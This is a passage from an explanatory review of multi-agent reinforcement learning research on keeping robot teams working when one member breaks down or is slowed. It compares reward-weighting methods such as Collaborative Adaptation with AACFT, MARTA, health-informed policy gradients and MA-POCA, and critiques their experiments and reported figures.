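Agent 2 was the only fast agent that counted the slow agent's reward, so one potential helper was apparently enough. The cycle needs three links between agents, compared with six if every agent counts every other agent's reward. For a team of 20, it would need 20 links instead of 380. A cycle also gives every agent a helper in advance, so the designer doesn't have to guess which one will be slow. However, the study tried only one slow agent in one position, and a cycle would offer little protection if an agent and its only helper both failed.

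### Agents with no weight on themselves

With the self-weights removed from the hierarchy, all three agents trained on agent 3's reward alone. Agents 1 and 2 earned very little themselves, although their relational rewards were high. In the researchers' videos, they helped agent 3 to a landmark and then either hovered around it, making small adjustments to its position, or eventually wandered off.

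The reward formula explains both behaviours. If a helper nudges agent 3 closer to a landmark's centre, from a distance of 0.15 to 0.05, agent 3's reward rises from 0.80 to 0.98 per step, and so does the helper's relational reward. Once agent 3 is at the centre, the helper can't raise its relational reward any further. The helper could cover a free landmark without reducing agent 3's reward, but that would earn it no more than staying or wandering off.

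Compared with the ordinary cycle, removing the self-weights raised agent 3's own reward but made the other two agents do much worse. Agent 2, which now trained only on agent 3's reward, stayed close to agent 3 even after it had reached a landmark. Agent 1's own reward and relational reward were both low. Only agent 3 counted agent 1's reward, and agent 3 was too slow to help it much.

Haeri and colleagues expected agent 1 to push agent 2 to another landmark once agent 3 no longer needed help, because agent 1 trained only on agent 2's reward, but they did not see this. They suggest that agent 1 couldn't learn to push agent 2 usefully because the two were equally fast. If so, putting a high weight on another agent's reward didn't help when the agent being trained had no way to raise that reward.

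In this pattern, agent 3 also had no incentive to reach a landmark, because its objective contained only agent 1's reward. Most of its own reward must therefore have come from agent 2's help or from luck. Agent 3 is thus the study's closest equivalent to an immobilised agent, although it could still move and might have got in agent 2's way.

The result also depends heavily on each agent learning separately. Without self-weights, the cycle gives every agent a column weight of 1, as the self-interested pattern does, so a VDN team training on the weighted sum would have the same objective under both patterns. With separate learners, the two patterns produced nearly opposite behaviour.

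### Repeated runs

The paper mentions no repeated training runs and no error bars. Its 5,000 test episodes average out random variation in starting positions, but they don't show whether retraining would produce the same behaviour. The descriptions of pushing and hovering come partly from watching videos, and the paper gives no count of either.

Such gaps are common in the field. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. It recommends ten independent training runs for each method.

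Findik and colleagues did use ten runs in their 2023 follow-up on relational networks and VDN, which included agents with handicaps from the start. In one test, two agents on a small grid each had to collect their own resource, but one could move only vertically. The best plan was for the unrestricted agent to push the restricted one to its resource before collecting its own. The team learned this plan in 2 of 10 runs with equal weights and in 8 of 10 with extra weight on the restricted agent.

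If those were the true success rates, a researcher who ran each version only once would see the extra weight do better 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases, both versions would succeed or both would fail, and in 4% the equal weights would look better. One run per pattern could easily have misled Haeri and colleagues about some patterns, though the broad contrast between shared and unshared rewards is unlikely to be due to chance.

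Unlike the 2022 study, the follow-up found that the extra weight raised both agents' average rewards, from −7.4 to 2.4 for the restricted agent and from −11.7 to 0.9 for the mobile agent that helped it. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both agents, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain. The plan was already the best one under equal weights, but the team usually failed to find it without the extra weight, which made it easier to learn.

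The result was similar when one agent had a smaller battery. It could make only five moves per episode, while the other agent could make ten, and one of the two resources was beyond the weaker agent's range. Teams trained with equal weights did not learn to send the stronger agent to the distant resource, but teams trained with extra weight on the weaker agent did. Average rewards rose from 0.3 to 7.9 for the weaker agent and from 2.0 to 5.0 for the stronger one.

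In a third test, the agents' interests conflicted. There was only one resource, and the restricted agent couldn't reach it without help. With extra weight on the restricted agent, the mobile agent helped it, and the restricted agent earned 7 and the mobile agent −3. With extra weight on the mobile agent, it took the resource itself, and the restricted agent earned −4 and the mobile agent 7. Helping therefore lowered the mobile agent's reward by 10 and raised the restricted agent's by 11. By the condition for when helping is worthwhile, a VDN team should help unless the mobile agent's column weight is more than 1.1 times the restricted agent's (ignoring discounting). Both results are consistent with this.

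### A handicap from the first episode

Haeri and colleagues used only weights of 0 and 1, so an agent either ignored a teammate's reward, counted it equally with its own, or counted it and ignored its own. The results can't show how small a weight on a teammate's reward would still have led an agent to help, or how far the self-weight could fall before the fast agents stopped seeking their own landmarks. Haeri and colleagues left fractional weights, negative weights and weights that change over time to future work.

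The landmarks were also always in the same places, so the agents could learn routes to particular spots. The study did not test new arrangements or larger teams, in which the weights may steer behaviour less reliably. When Findik and colleagues had four robots cross a narrow passage, the team learned the expected order in 8 of 10 runs. In the other two, the robots behind the prioritised one crossed in a random order.

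The most important difference from a breakdown is that agent 3 was slow from the first training episode. The fast agents never learned to rely on a healthy teammate, so they had no division of labour to abandon. They also had half a million episodes of exploring alongside the slow agent to discover that pushing it could increase reward. A team that settles into a routine before one member fails has neither advantage.

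## Raising the failed agent's weight after a breakdown

Collaborative Adaptation is a method for teams that have already learned a routine when one member fails. It changes the weight matrix partway through training to give the failed agent's rewards more weight. Findik and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 workshop paper and tested it on two tasks in 2024. In the four-robot grid world, teams trained with the method scored higher after the breakdown than before it, while ordinary VDN teams did far worse.

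### The method step by step

Until something fails, training works much as in VDN. A memory stores each step of an episode with every robot's own reward. After each episode, the learner draws ten batches of 32 steps from the memory and computes the weighted team reward, $r_{\text{team}}=\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j$, for each step. It then adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared error in the team value $Q_{\text{tot}}$

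$$L=\big(r_{\text{team}}+\gamma\max_{u'}Q^{-}_{\text{tot}}(s',u')-Q_{\text{tot}}(s,u)\big)^2$$

where $u$ is the joint action of all the robots. $Q^{-}_{\text{tot}}$ comes from older copies of the networks, which the learner refreshes every 200 episodes so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

After a breakdown, the procedure is:

1. A detector reports that a failure has happened and which robot has failed.
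2. A new matrix, in which all the robots favour the failed one, replaces the old matrix.
3. The exploration rate $\varepsilon$ goes back up.
4. Training continues with the same networks and the new team reward.

Findik and colleagues restrict weights to between 0 and 1 but don't give the new matrix's values in the text. Suppose every robot puts a weight of 1 on itself and on the failed robot. The failed robot's column weight is then 4, the highest possible in a team of four, and the team reward is $r_1+r_2+r_3+4r_4$. If the failed robot gets a resource, the team reward rises by 40. If a working robot takes the same resource, it rises by only 10. With equal weights, it would rise by 10 in both cases.

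The extra 30 can also justify a slow rescue. If one resource is left and no robot is standing on a resource location, each step lowers the weighted team reward by 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. Ignoring discounting, the team would therefore accept a rescue that takes up to four steps longer than sending a working robot to the resource, even though four extra steps lower the unweighted reward by 16. Findik and colleagues say that working agents can either help the failed agent directly or complete its task for it. These weights favour helping it directly, unless that takes much longer.

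The new matrix also immediately changes the value of steps stored before the breakdown, because the memory holds each agent's own rewards and the learner applies the weights only when it draws a step. In the example, an old step in which the failed robot walked to a resource now earns 40, although the robot can no longer walk. This could make the outdated memories even more misleading than under equal weights.

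It is unclear whether the method weights the robots' action values as well as their rewards. The pseudo-code weights both, but the text describes weighting only the rewards in the grid world. If all the column weights are positive, weighting the action values doesn't change which joint action is best, because each network can cancel the weight by scaling its output. It does change how strongly each update affects each network. The failed robot's network would tend to get the largest corrections, even though its choices no longer have any effect.

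### The grid-world experiment

The task is the four-robot grid world described earlier. The reward is +10 for collecting a resource, with a penalty of 1 per step for each uncollected one, and robots can push an idle neighbour. Only one robot can collect each resource, and a robot that pushes another stays in its own cell. The episode ends when the robots have collected all the resources or reached the step limit.

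At episode 5,000, Findik and colleagues immobilised one robot, which they call the green agent. They compared independent deep Q-networks, ordinary VDN and VDN with Collaborative Adaptation, training each ten times and resetting exploration after the breakdown. The table gives average rewards with 95% confidence intervals. The post-breakdown figures come from the end of training.

| Method | Team total before | Team total after | Failed robot before | Failed robot after |
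|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 24.00 ± 0.00 | −1.00 ± 22.59 | 6.00 ± 0.00 | −12.70 ± 6.45 |
| VDN | 22.20 ± 1.64 | −240.00 ± 72.87 | 5.70 ± 0.40 | −35.70 ± 28.60 |
| VDN with Collaborative Adaptation | 22.20 ± 2.38 | 37.00 ± 1.49 | 5.60 ± 0.74 | 10.50 ± 0.93 |

In the teams trained with Collaborative Adaptation, two robots learned to rescue the green one together. The red robot pushed it down one cell, and the orange robot then pushed it one cell to the right, to the nearest resource. The paper doesn't report how many of the ten runs ended this way, but none can have scored as low as −400, because a single such run would have pulled the average below zero even if the other nine had scored 37.

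VDN teams learned to push the failed robot towards a resource in 40% of runs. In the other 60%, the robots got stuck pushing each other or collected resources without helping. The paper doesn't give separate scores for the two groups. If the four successful runs scored about 22, as the teams had before the breakdown, the other six must have averaged about −415.

The independent learners behaved differently from run to run. Once three resources were gone, sometimes nobody took the last one and the penalties continued, sometimes a working robot collected it, and sometimes one robot pushed the failed robot while another went for the resource. Findik and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate help. Collaborative Adaptation raised the total reward by 38 points compared with these teams. The failed robot's reward accounts for 23.2 of those points and the red robot's for 12.3. The other two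 robots' rewards differed little between the methods.

In this experiment, the extra weight does not seem to have made the working robots neglect their own resources. The red robot averaged 9.9 at the end of training and the orange robot 9.7, compared with 5.7 and 5.4 before the breakdown. The blue robot, which takes no part in the rescue as the paper describes it, rose from 5.5 to 6.9.

The VDN result is harder to explain as a lack of help. A working robot could end the penalties by taking the last resource itself, as some independent learners did. Even under the equal-weight team reward, a VDN team would have scored far better by doing this than by losing hundreds of points, but most of the teams didn't learn a good way to finish. The extra weight therefore probably made a good plan easier to learn, as well as making the rescue more valuable.

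### Why the total was higher after the breakdown

An immobilised robot can't do anything that a healthy robot couldn't do by staying idle. If the starting positions, rules and scoring stay the same, the best possible team total can't be higher after the breakdown than before it. Yet the average rose from 22.2 to 37, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The teams may have settled on a poor plan before the breakdown. None of the three methods averaged more than 24, so the teams would have had to miss the best total by at least 13 points. The independent learners scored exactly 6 per robot in every run. One simple plan that fits this score is for every robot to lose 4 on its first step and gain 10 by reaching a resource on its second. Teams can settle on a plan that isn't the best one, so the totals alone can't rule out this explanation.

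But it doesn't explain the failed robot's average of 10.5. After the first push, the robot is still one cell away from the nearest resource. Because that resource is uncollected, the robot loses at least 1 before it gains 10, so the rescue can earn it no more than 9 under the stated rules. To average 10.5, it would have to collect a second resource in some runs, which the paper doesn't mention.

The scoring may also have included a reward missing from the list of rules, because Findik and colleagues mention a "reward for pushing" when describing the independent learners. Such a reward could explain why the two helpers scored so much higher than before. It could explain the failed robot's score only if the robot being pushed earned something too.

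The increase from 22.2 to 37 is therefore weak evidence that a team can do better with a broken member than with a healthy one. The differences between the three methods after the breakdown are more informative, if all three were scored the same way. These differences are also too large to be due to chance, because the three confidence intervals for the team total do not overlap.

### Separating the weights from the information

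Findik and colleagues gave Collaborative Adaptation more information than the other two methods. All three got a burst of exploration at the right time, but only Collaborative Adaptation also used the identity of the failed robot and a matrix chosen to suit the situation. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of a correct diagnosis, a suitable matrix and retraining.

The researchers could separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the information by running VDN with equal weights and giving every network an input that identifies the failed robot. If these teams also recovered, the information would be enough. In this experiment, the same robot fails permanently in every run, so the input would mainly help the networks distinguish experience before the breakdown from experience after it. Varying which robot fails would strengthen the test.

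A second control would switch the matrix at the same time but put the extra weight on a working robot. The size of the change and the scale of the rewards would be the same, so only the choice of robot would differ. If the teams still avoided the collapse, the benefit would come from favouring any one robot, perhaps because this makes it easier to settle on a plan. If they collapsed as the VDN teams did, the benefit would depend on giving the extra weight to the failed robot.

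Training new VDN teams with the robot immobilised from the first episode would also be useful. These teams would have no old routine to unlearn and no misleading experience in memory. If they solved the task reliably with equal weights, the difficulty would lie in changing an established policy. A designer could then try clearing the memory or restarting the networks before changing any agent's reward.

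The closest existing evidence is the two-agent test described earlier, in which Findik and colleagues got far more successful runs by putting extra weight on an agent that could move only vertically. The test involved no breakdown to detect and no old routine to change, so the result suggests that the weights themselves can help. But the researchers had to know which agent needed the extra weight, and they didn't test putting it on the wrong one.

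Findik and colleagues also say that Collaborative Adaptation speeds up recovery, but the table compares the teams only at the end of training, and the text gives no figure for how many episodes each method needed to recover. Comparing recovery times would require a threshold, such as 90% of the total before the breakdown, and a count of the episodes each run took to reach it. For robots that have to keep working while they relearn, the reward lost during recovery could matter as much as the final score.

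### Finding out which robot has failed

Findik and colleagues assume a failure detector, which they didn't build or test. They suggest it could notice a failure from a drop in the team's collective reward and identify the failed robot by movements that differ from those it learned in training. *Resilient robot teams*, a 2022 review of how groups of robots adapt to changes, classifies multi-agent reinforcement learning methods as adapting by trial and error and using generic change detection. Collaborative Adaptation also learns by trial and error, but it needs more specific information, namely which robot has failed.

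An immobilised robot should be easy to identify if the detector can compare its commands with its movements. A robot that is commanded to move several times but stays in the same cell, with nothing in its way, has probably failed. A slowed robot is harder to identify because congestion or a detour can also delay a healthy robot.

Rewards alone can point to the wrong robot. At the end of training, the failed robot in the VDN teams had the highest average reward of the four, at −35.7, while the working robots averaged between −63.6 and −74.2. A detector that picked the robot with the lowest reward at that point would usually have chosen a healthy one. (A real detector would have to decide much sooner, when the rewards might have looked different.)

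More sophisticated detectors can have a similar problem when one agent's failure disrupts the others, because an affected agent may trigger the alarm before the agent that caused the failure. *Interpretable Failure Analysis In Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* presents a method that first flags whichever agent crosses a warning threshold. To address such cases, it then checks that result by analysing how sensitive the critics are to the agents and tracing how the failure spread.

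If the detector wrongly flags a healthy robot as failed, the new matrix would favour that robot over the one that needs help. In the earlier example, the column weights would add up to 7, and the failed robot's weight would be only 1. Its share of the total would be a seventh, instead of the quarter it would have had if the matrix had stayed the same.

A simple experiment in the 2023 follow-up on relational networks suggests how much such a mistake could reduce a team's reward. Two healthy agents shared a grid with one resource, which was closer to the red agent. When Findik and colleagues put extra weight on the red agent, it took the resource and earned 9.0, while the blue agent earned −2.0, for a total of 7.0. When they put the extra weight on the blue agent, the red agent left the resource to the blue agent. The blue agent then earned 7.0 and the red agent −4.2, for a total of 2.8. The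 researchers chose these weights to show that they could steer the team, but the team would respond the same way to weights based on a wrong diagnosis.

### Physical robots and larger teams

The same laboratory has used weighted VDN with physical robots. For the narrow-passage task, Findik and colleagues built a copy of the grid in their laboratory and used four TurtleBot4s, which are small wheeled robots. They mapped the area so that the robots could locate themselves in it. At each step, the trained policy sent every robot a command to stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The policies worked outside the simulator, but no robot broke down during these tests.

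In the simulated version of the task with two robots, either robot could cross first under ordinary VDN, depending on the run, and both averaged a reward of about 4.1. When the blue robot had extra weight, it crossed first and earned 4.4, while the red robot earned 3.8. The combined reward was nearly the same, so the weights changed only which robot went first.

With three robots, the weights could also lower the total. Two robots started on the left and one on the right, and the quickest plan was for the two on the left to cross one after the other. The researchers chose weights that favoured a slower order, with the robot from the right crossing between them. The team followed that order, and its unweighted total fell from about 12.4 to 11.3. A matrix meant to speed up recovery could similarly lead a team to keep to a priority that does more harm than good.

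Some runs with four robots had missed the intended crossing order. Findik and colleagues then trained all the robots for 1,000 episodes, froze the network of the highest-priority robot, and trained only the others for the next 9,000. With this change, the robot meant to cross second did so consistently. Its average reward rose from 3.61 to 4.20, and the team's total rose from 14.9 to 15.6, slightly above ordinary VDN's 15.1.

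Freezing might suit a team with an immobilised robot even better. That robot's choices have no effect, so its network has nothing useful left to learn, and freezing it would give the other robots one fewer changing network to adapt to. Findik and colleagues didn't combine freezing with Collaborative Adaptation in their 2024 experiments.

Findik and colleagues also warn that setting the weights by hand becomes impractical as teams grow. A full matrix for 20 agents has 400 entries. A VDN team that trains on the weighted team reward has fewer weights to set, because only the column weights matter. After a single failure, a designer could change only the failed agent's column weight. The right value would still depend on how much help the agent needs and how much the team loses by providing it. Findik and colleagues suggest that future methods could work out the team structure from differences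 in the agents' behaviour and abilities.

No independent replication of the grid-world result appears to have been published by December 2026. The 2024 paper left for future work both tests on teams with several failures and comparisons with other leading methods. Its second experiment, on a simulated walking robot, cut the failed agent's weight to zero instead of raising it. Later research has also tried to prepare teams for failures before they happen. In MARTA, Mguni and colleagues choose which failures to introduce during training, because random or constant failures can make a team too cautious. That approach doesn't test whether a team that has already learned a routine recovers better when the failed agent's reward counts for more.

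## Lowering the failed agent's weight, and methods that share no reward

In their other test of Collaborative Adaptation, Findik and colleagues lowered the failed agent's weight instead of raising it. They simulated a four-legged walking robot with a separate agent controlling each leg. After one leg stopped moving, they set the weight the other agents gave to that leg's agent to zero, and the robot learned to walk almost as far as before. This was a less drastic change than setting a weight on rewards to zero, because the weights in this test applied to the agents' estimated action values.

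### A robot with an agent in each leg

The simulated robot, Ant, has a freely moving body and four legs with two joints each. At every step, each agent sets a torque between −1 and 1 for each joint of its leg. The agents get only a team reward, which is the robot's forward speed plus 0.01 for staying upright, minus a penalty for large actions. The team also loses 100 if the robot turns over. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

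A torque can take any value in its range, so an ordinary deep Q-network can't list a value for every action. Findik and colleagues used Q-functionals, networks that turn the state into the coefficients of a function. The function then gives the value of any action. In a closely related experiment, Findik, Robinette and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Q-Functionals*, used a polynomial with six coefficients for the two torques $a_1$ and $a_2$:

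$$Q = k_0 + k_1a_1 + k_2a_2 + k_3a_1^2 + k_4a_1a_2 + k_5a_2^2$$

The agent evaluates this for many random actions at once and picks the best.

CA-MQF (Mixed Q-Functionals with Collaborative Adaptation) adds the four agents' values into a weighted team value. Findik and colleagues compared it with MADDPG and with independent Q-functionals, in which each leg learns separately. They immobilised one leg at episode 30,000 and trained for another 30,000 episodes. The table gives averages over three runs with 95% confidence intervals.

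| Method | Reward before | Reward after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-functionals | 568.86 ± 16.06 | 369.95 ± 204.02 | 10.37 ± 0.33 | 8.81 ± 1.65 |
| MADDPG | 296.24 ± 15.64 | 340.23 ± 20.02 | 13.81 ± 0.25 | 11.37 ± 0.40 |
| CA-MQF | 724.38 ± 19.16 | 768.02 ± 14.55 | 13.20 ± 0.43 | 12.80 ± 0.14 |

CA-MQF earned the most reward both before and after the failure. But its increase from 724 to 768 is poor evidence that the weight change helped, because MADDPG has no such weights and its reward also rose by 44. CA-MQF's lead over MADDPG therefore stayed at 428.

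Both teams earned more while covering less ground. Over an episode, the total reward for forward speed depends only on the distance covered, and the bonus for staying upright can't exceed 1. The extra reward must therefore have come from smaller actions or fewer falls. An immobilised leg might reduce the penalty for large actions, and all the teams had trained for twice as long by then. The experiment had no robot that trained for 60,000 episodes with four working legs, so it can't separate the effect of the damage from that of the extra training.

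The distances are better evidence of recovery. CA-MQF lost 3% of its distance, compared with 15% for the independent learners and 18% for MADDPG. The independent learners' results also varied widely between runs. The interval for their reward after the failure is 166 to 574, which includes their reward before the failure.

However, Findik and colleagues didn't test Mixed Q-Functionals with the weights left unchanged after the failure. Training the legs on one combined value may have been enough for the recovery, whatever the weights were.

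The Relational Q-Functionals experiment used the same robot, kind of failure and weighted sum of values. Over three runs, the average reward rose from 663.74 ± 48.24 to 732.63 ± 51.19. These intervals overlap, so the increase may be due to chance. The robot stayed upright in 87% of test episodes before the failure and 88% after it. With independent learners, it stayed upright in 98% before and 87% after, while the reward fell from 566 to 381. Those rewards are so close to the ones in the table that the two papers may have tested the same trained networks. The second experiment therefore adds little independent support, and it lacks a version with unchanged weights.

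### Weighting values instead of rewards

Unlike the grid-world robots, the legs have no rewards of their own to weight, so the weights go on their values instead:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,Q_j=\sum_j c_j\,Q_j$$

As with rewards, only the column weights $c_j$ matter in the sum, but their effect is different, as an example shows. Suppose a team of two agents can follow one of two plans. Plan A earns a reward of 5 for agent 1 only, and plan B earns a reward of 3 for agent 2 only. The column weights are 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2.

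If the weights apply to the rewards, plan A is worth 5 and plan B is worth 6, so the team learns plan B. If they apply to the values, the team still receives a reward of 5 for plan A and 3 for plan B, so plan A remains the better plan. Training fits the weighted sum of values to those rewards, and agent 2's network can compensate for the weight by learning outputs half as large as it would otherwise.

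This rescaling works for any positive column weights. If ordinary VDN would learn the values $Q^*_j$, a weighted team can represent exactly the same team value with outputs of $Q^*_j/c_j$:

$$\sum_j c_j\,\frac{Q^*_j}{c_j}=\sum_j Q^*_j$$

The objective and every agent's best action therefore stay the same, provided that the networks can scale their outputs freely.

The weights do affect how learning proceeds. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the training target and $Q_{\text{tot}}$, and let $\theta_j$ be the parameters of agent $j$'s network. With the target held fixed, the gradient of the squared error is:

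$$\frac{\partial\,\delta^2}{\partial\theta_j}=-2\,\delta\,c_j\,\frac{\partial Q_j}{\partial\theta_j}$$

A column weight of 4 makes the gradient four times as large as a column weight of 1 does. Under plain gradient descent, $Q_j$ then changes four times as much in one update, and its contribution to the team value, $c_jQ_j$, changes 16 times as much. Findik and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels one of the two factors of 4. The contribution would therefore change about four times as fast. Weights like these don't change which solution is best, but they could help a team find a good solution sooner or keep it from settling on a bad one.

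If the column weight is zero, the agent's network cannot compensate by changing its output. The agent's value drops out of the sum, and its network receives no gradient and stops learning. The other three legs' values then have to account for the whole team reward. This could help after a breakdown, because the failed leg's network still assigns different values to commands that no longer move anything. Those old estimates would otherwise distort the team value until training corrected them.

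The column weight may not have fallen to zero in the experiment. Findik and colleagues say only that the working legs' weights on the failed leg dropped to zero. If every weight was 1 at first and the failed leg kept its weight on itself, its column weight would have fallen from 4 to 1. The failed leg's value would then have stayed in the sum, and the change in weight would have affected only the course of learning.

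In either case, the team's goal before and after the change was to walk forward without large actions or falls. The working legs had never earned reward from the failed leg's success, so the change did not remove any such reward.

### When to raise the weight and when to lower it

The grid world and the walking robot suggest raising the failed agent's weight when helpers can still improve its reward, and lowering it when the agent's signal is unreliable or no agent can influence it. In the grid world, two pushes could earn the stuck robot +10, and its reward correctly reflected this. The failed leg had no reward that the other agents could improve, and Findik and colleagues lowered its weight because they considered its action values unreliable.

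This rule is an inference from two experiments, and Findik and colleagues don't state it. They weighted rewards in one experiment and values in the other, so the two results aren't opposite outcomes of the same test. They didn't try lowering the weight on the stuck robot or raising the weight on the failed leg. They would have learned little about helping from raising the leg's weight, since a larger positive weight on a value doesn't change the objective.

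A better test would use a task in which every agent has its own reward and helpers can reach the failed agent in only some episodes. If the rule is right, a high weight should improve the team's results only in those episodes. A low weight should do better in the rest, where time spent on the failed agent is wasted.

### Leaving out the failed agent's data

A team can also adapt without any agent counting another's reward. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the networks learn from and what information they use. Their method, AACFT, builds on MADDPG. It removes a failed agent's errors from the loss that trains the critics:

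$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i F_i\,(Q_i-y_i)^2\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the training target for agent $i$'s critic, and $F_i$ is 1 if the agent works and 0 if it has failed. The same factor stops updates to the failed agent's actor. Like a zero column weight, it stops the failed agent's networks from learning, but unlike one, it removes nothing from the working agents' objectives, because each agent has its own critic.

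The working agents' critics still receive inputs about the failed agent. Shi and colleagues replace the failed agent's observations in those inputs with an extreme number that marks the failure. They also add attention, a network component that learns how much each input should count, so the critics can learn to ignore the marker. A working agent's actor keeps its last observation of the failed teammate if the teammate's position still matters to the task. Otherwise, the actor receives the same marker.

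Two of their tasks resemble the two cases of the raise-or-lower rule. In both, three agents chase a fleeing target and have to stay within communication range of each other. In the abandonment task, the working agents should carry on without the failed one. In the recovery task, agent 3 carries valuable resources, and if it fails, agent 2 has to touch it to retrieve them. After agent 3 failed, agent 2's actor gave all its attention to agent 3's location, then shifted to the target once it had the resources. Agent 2 learned to switch between helping and chasing only because the designer had made recovery part of the task, since attention alone would have given it no reason to go back.

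Ordinary MADDPG, trained without failures, completed the chase in 87.2% of tests when all three agents worked, but in only 38.2% when one failed at the fifth step. In one example, the other two agents approached the target but then wandered in place until it escaped. AACFT completed the chase in 77.0% to 84.6% of tests with a failure, depending on when the failure happened, and in 84.1% of tests without one.

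These figures overstate the benefit of the new design, because AACFT had trained with failures and the ordinary team had not. Shi and colleagues also compared AACFT with methods that had trained with failures, using four training runs for each. AACFT did better in most cases, but ordinary MADDPG came close in a task where the agents had to divide landmarks among themselves, and a version with separate critics for different failures beat AACFT when agent 2 failed in the recovery task.

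Shi and colleagues also addressed outdated memories, by drawing stored steps more often if the networks still make large errors on them. Late in training, their method drew steps from after a failure nearly 30% more often than random sampling would have. In a patrol task where the failure gave the other agents a new target, AACFT learned no effective strategy without this sampling and did much better with it. It might also help the grid-world teams, whose memories were full of steps from before the breakdown.

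An older method reduces a damaged agent's influence on learning gradually. Allen, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Health-Informed Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a health $h_i$ between 0 and 1. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to some measure of credit. Allen and colleagues defined agent $i$'s credit as:

$$\Psi_i=h_i\,\big(G-V(s\text{ with }h_i=0)\big)$$

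$G$ is the return the team earned, and $V$ is the return it would have expected if agent $i$ had been out of action. Suppose the team earns 100 and would have expected 70 without the agent. A healthy agent gets a credit of 30, an agent at half health gets 15, and an agent that has stopped working gets 0.

Multiplying by health matters because a damaged agent may be unable to carry out the action its policy chooses. Training would then credit an action that never happened. All the agents in this study used copies of one policy, so misleading data from a damaged agent could also have made the healthy agents perform worse.

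Allen and colleagues tested the method in three simulations where agents could drop out. In the first, agents had to cover landmarks, one of which could destroy any agent that came near it. In the second, they had to form a communication chain past a similar hazard. In the third, walking robots carried a package together, and a robot that fell over couldn't move again. The method usually earned more reward than the alternatives, and its advantage tended to grow with team size. With five walkers, a method in which each agent estimated value from its own observations did about as well, but its average depended heavily on one run in which the robots slid the package along by shaking instead of walking.

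The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from multiplying by health, because the main alternative with a centralised critic lacked both the health factor and the comparison with a missing agent. The method also gives healthy agents no extra reward for repairing or assisting a damaged one, so they help only if doing so raises the team's return.

### Practising with failures

Teams can also prepare for failures by training with them. Pina, De Silva and Artaud tried this in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, with six agents that had to cut down trees, some of which needed several agents at once. They used QMIX, a relative of VDN that combines the agents' values with a learned function instead of a plain sum. One agent acted at random during part of the training. When one agent acted at random in testing, this team earned more reward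 than a team trained without failures, and it did just as well as that team when all six agents worked.

The benefit disappeared with two failures. Both teams' rewards fell sharply when two agents acted at random in testing, and the team that had trained with two failures seemed to do worse than the other. Its failures had also lasted 700,000 training steps instead of 200,000, so the number of failed agents may not have been the only cause. Pina and colleagues suggest independent learners as a possible way to adapt to such failures.

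MARTA, the method by Mguni and colleagues, also trains teams with failures but learns which ones to cause. At each step, a program called the Switcher chooses one agent to malfunction, or none. Another program, the Adversary, then picks the faulty action. The Switcher gains whatever the team loses, minus a fixed penalty for each malfunction. If the penalty is 2, a malfunction is worth causing when it lowers the team's return by 5, but not when it lowers it by 1.

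The cost determines how hard the training is. If it is close to zero, the Switcher can gain by causing malfunctions everywhere, and the team may learn to be too cautious. If it is high, malfunctions become rare and the team gets little practice. Where the right cost isn't obvious, a designer can instead give the Switcher a fixed number of malfunctions. In a simulated road network, the Switcher concentrated them at the intersections and the points where vehicles enter or leave.

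Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX and VDN and trained each version three times. Final returns under malfunctions improved in every task they report, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Method | Without MARTA | With MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road network | QMIX | −54.2 ± 1.1 | −48.2 ± 4.7 |
| Road network | VDN | −40.1 ± 2.2 | −24.9 ± 0.8 |
| Battle with three units | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 |
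| Battle with eight units | VDN | 5.08 ± 0.38 | 5.58 ± 0.54 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. In the battle with three units, the return more than doubled, but the runs without MARTA varied so much that the size of the gain is uncertain. Practising with failures can also slow learning. On the road network, QMIX with MARTA did worse than ordinary QMIX early in training and overtook it only later.

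The team did much worse when Mguni and colleagues replaced the malfunctions chosen by the Switcher with random ones. They also compared MARTA with EIR, an existing method for teams with unreliable members. The two performed about equally when the malfunctioning agent was always the same, but MARTA did better when any agent could malfunction at any time.

MARTA needs only a team reward, with no advance information about which agent will fail, and the trained team runs without the Switcher or the Adversary. But its agents learn to maximize the team's return despite a malfunction, which isn't the same as learning to help the malfunctioning agent.

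### Credit for agents that have dropped out

Credit may also need to go the other way, from working agents to one that is already gone. Cohen and colleagues call this posthumous credit assignment. It concerns the failed agent's row of the weight matrix, whereas sharing that agent's reward changes its column.

In the Dungeon Escape task, five agents have to leave through a locked door. A dragon holds the key and drops it only when an agent runs into the dragon, which removes both of them. If another agent then takes the key to the door, the whole group earns +1. An independent learner has no record of what happens after the collision, so it learns that running into the dragon earns nothing.

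Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, estimates the value of the group from whichever agents are still active. When an agent drops out, the training target for its last action includes the expected return of those who remain:

$$y=r+\gamma\,V(\text{remaining agents})$$

This is a one-step version of the target they use. Suppose the collision earns nothing, the other four are then 90% likely to escape, and the discount is negligible. The sacrifice then has a value of about 0.9. To work out an agent's share of the credit, the method subtracts an estimate based on every agent's observations and the other agents' actions, but not the agent's own action.

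The usual alternative keeps the missing agent in an absorbing state, a placeholder that stays in the critic's input until the episode ends. This also lets later rewards count towards the agent's earlier actions, but the placeholders make learning harder. Cohen and colleagues showed this by training networks to compute the average of two to ten numbers. An ordinary network needed more training when more of its inputs could be placeholders. A network with attention could take fewer inputs instead of placeholders, and it learned faster.

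In Dungeon Escape, the independent learners at first succeeded about half the time, when an agent bumped into the dragon by accident. Their reward then declined as they learned to avoid the dragon. COMA, an established method with a centralised critic and absorbing states, eventually found the best strategy, but MA-POCA learned it much faster and its results varied less across ten runs.

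## How the changed sum misdirects working agents

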